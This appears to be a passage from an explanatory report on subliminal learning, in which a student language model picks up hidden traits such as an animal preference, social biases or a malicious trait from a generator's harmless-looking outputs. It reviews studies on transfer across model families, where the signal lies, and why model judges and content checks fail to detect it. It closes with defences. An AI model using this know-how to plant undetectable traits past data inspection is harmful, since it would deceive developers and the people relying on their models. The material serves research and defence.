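A student does not always pick up a generator's trait, even when both start from the same point. Zhang and Chen trained generators to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students from the same starting point on only the generators' outputs for digits. Two small convolutional networks passed on almost none of the confusion, while a simpler, narrow network passed on about 41 per cent of it. In the theorem's terms, the outputs the students learned from reflected very little of the change.

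### When generator and student differ

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points. Liu and colleagues tested this with three model families, each of which generated 40,000 number sequences. For every student, they picked the 10,000 sequences from each generator whose probability under that student increased most with the owl prompt, compared with neutral prompts. This selection should have made transfer between families more likely. The table shows how often each student then named owls.

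| Generator | Qwen student (%) | Llama student (%) | Gemma student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

The malicious trait showed the same contrast. It appeared in 45.2 per cent of the Qwen student's answers after training on Qwen's numbers, but in at most 0.4 per cent after training on numbers from another model family.

The theorem includes a shared start in a sufficient condition for transfer, so transfer might also happen without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it can. They worked mainly with small Pythia models and compared each student's probability of naming the animal with that of control students. When generator and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students scored above every control, and their median gain was 35 percentage points.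 When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between the Pythia and OLMo model families, the figures were 14 per cent and 2.5 points. These results are well above chance, but the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that made the Pythia students worse at language.

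The advantage of a shared model disappeared when students learned from the generator's full next-token probabilities instead of its text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The probabilities include one for "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears, so filtering the text can't remove that probability. Leaving animal names out of the calculation sharply reduced the transfer.

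Traits may also pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered a broad range of subjects. Tang and colleagues point out that such text can carry more meaning than numbers, so some of this transfer may come from hints that the filters missed. A dataset of biographies or news stories is more like this text than like the number lists.

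### Where the signal is and what the student learns

Liu and colleagues measure the signal in a single answer as

gap = log p(answer | owl prompt) − log p(answer | neutral prompt)

If the owl prompt raises the probability of a list from 1.0 to 1.2 in a million, the gap is about 0.18. Individual gaps can be negative, but their average over the generator's own answers can't be, because the generator samples answers according to their probability under the owl prompt. The gap of one answer only weakly predicts its effect on the student, with a correlation between 0.05 and 0.27 for a single training step. For groups of answers over 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. The signal is therefore weakest for an inspector who reads one text at a time.

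In work presented in 2026, Schrodi and colleagues trace most of the signal to a small share of tokens, which they call divergence tokens. These occur where generators with different preferences would predict different next tokens. After "817, 53", for example, a generator with a preference for owls might predict 29, and one with a preference for cats might predict 43. This shows where the signal is in the data, but not how the student acquires a preference for owls from it.

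Blank and colleagues explain the transfer by a single direction in the generator's internal activations, which is the average difference that the system prompt makes to them. Adding this direction to a generator without the prompt produced numbers that passed on the preference. Removing it from a generator with the prompt stopped nearly all of the transfer. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar direction, and cancelling that change removed more than half of the student's new behaviour. The explanation also fits the cases where transfer failed. For four of 16 animals, including rabbits and frogs, adding the direction never made Qwen name the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

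Hadley and Gultepe argue that students inherit the type of intervention as well as its meaning. They gave some generators a system prompt and added a direction to the activations of others at one layer. Students of the generators with altered activations developed a matching direction at that same layer. Students of the prompted generators did not, although they came to like cats at least as much. They also tried to learn a single direction directly from the numbers, which worked for data from the generators with altered activations but not for data from the prompted ones.

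This conflicts with the results of Blank and colleagues, whose generators were mostly prompted. Part of the conflict may come from how each study measured its reference direction. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the system prompt. A student could follow one direction without following the other. This difference doesn't explain why learning a new direction from the prompted data failed. The studies also used different models and layers, so the question remains open.

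Researchers also disagree about whether the order of the numbers matters. In earlier experiments with larger, instruction-trained models, shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect. Tang and colleagues instead drew every number at random, preserving only how often the generator had used each one as its first number. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. For some models, comparing number counts with those in a control dataset might therefore reveal that something had changed, but not what it was.

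Hadley and Gultepe's experiment with random noise suggests that the links between numbers and traits are arbitrary. If the transfer relied on learned associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives, adding noise to the models' parameters should have weakened it. Instead, adding the same noise to the generator and the student made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. Hadley and Gultepe concede that this doesn't prove noise causes the effect in unaltered models.

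Studies also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues saw it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and with optimisers that scale each parameter's step separately. Tang and colleagues found it in a small Pythia model trained with neither, so a developer can't count on a different training method to prevent it.

### How much this matters for real datasets

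Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that social biases can also pass to a student model through text that looks harmless. How often this happens by accident is unknown. Most demonstrations use small open models and generators that researchers deliberately gave one strong trait. They also usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). For a developer using an ordinary generator from a different model family than the student, visible bias in the text, such as skewed portrayals of nurses, is probably a greater risk than a hidden signal.

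The risk is greater when a company trains a model on output from its own model family, which is common. Kitkana and Arora note that developers often start a student from parameters derived from its generator because the student then learns better. If the generator were an exact, unprompted copy of the student, Δ would be zero and there would be nothing new to pass on. But the generator has often had further post-training or runs with a system prompt. Putting a persona in a system prompt is the same general kind of intervention as giving a model a love of owls, although the examples in a dataset generated with thousands of different personas would not share a single preference.

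Existing checks on content are a poor defence. Hadley and Gultepe report that neither model judges nor models given the examples in a prompt could identify the trait in Cloud and colleagues' data. In their own tests, they found no signal in the original model's activations on the data. They did find one in its gradients, but only for generators with altered activations, and only because they already knew which directions to look for.

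Recording which model wrote each text preserves information that isn't apparent from the text. The record should name the exact version, the base model behind it, any later fine-tuning and the system prompt. A family name is too vague, because models of different sizes in the same family can't share starting parameters. If developers later find a fault in the generator, they can use the record to identify which datasets and student models to re-examine. They can't use it to work out what the fault is, and it may lack the base model if a commercial service doesn't disclose it.

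Choosing a generator from a different model family from the student's reduces the hidden transfer, at least for text. It does not reduce bias that is visible in the data, such as the shortage of male nurses, because a student from any family can learn it.

The student needs its own tests, which can follow the design of the number experiments. A developer can compare the student with the model before training and with a control student trained on similar text from an unaltered generator. Several runs are necessary because the results vary so much. The test should also include the system prompt used in training, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect weakened or vanished when the prompt changed. The recruitment firm could test its student with the gender swap from *Bias in Bios*, even if the training texts looked balanced.

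Developers who know which trait to look for can also counter it during training. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the student model from drifting along the direction linked to the trait, and the share of malicious answers fell from 29.5 to 6.4 per cent with no loss of accuracy on the number task. The penalty requires measuring the trait in advance, so it can't protect against a trait nobody suspects.
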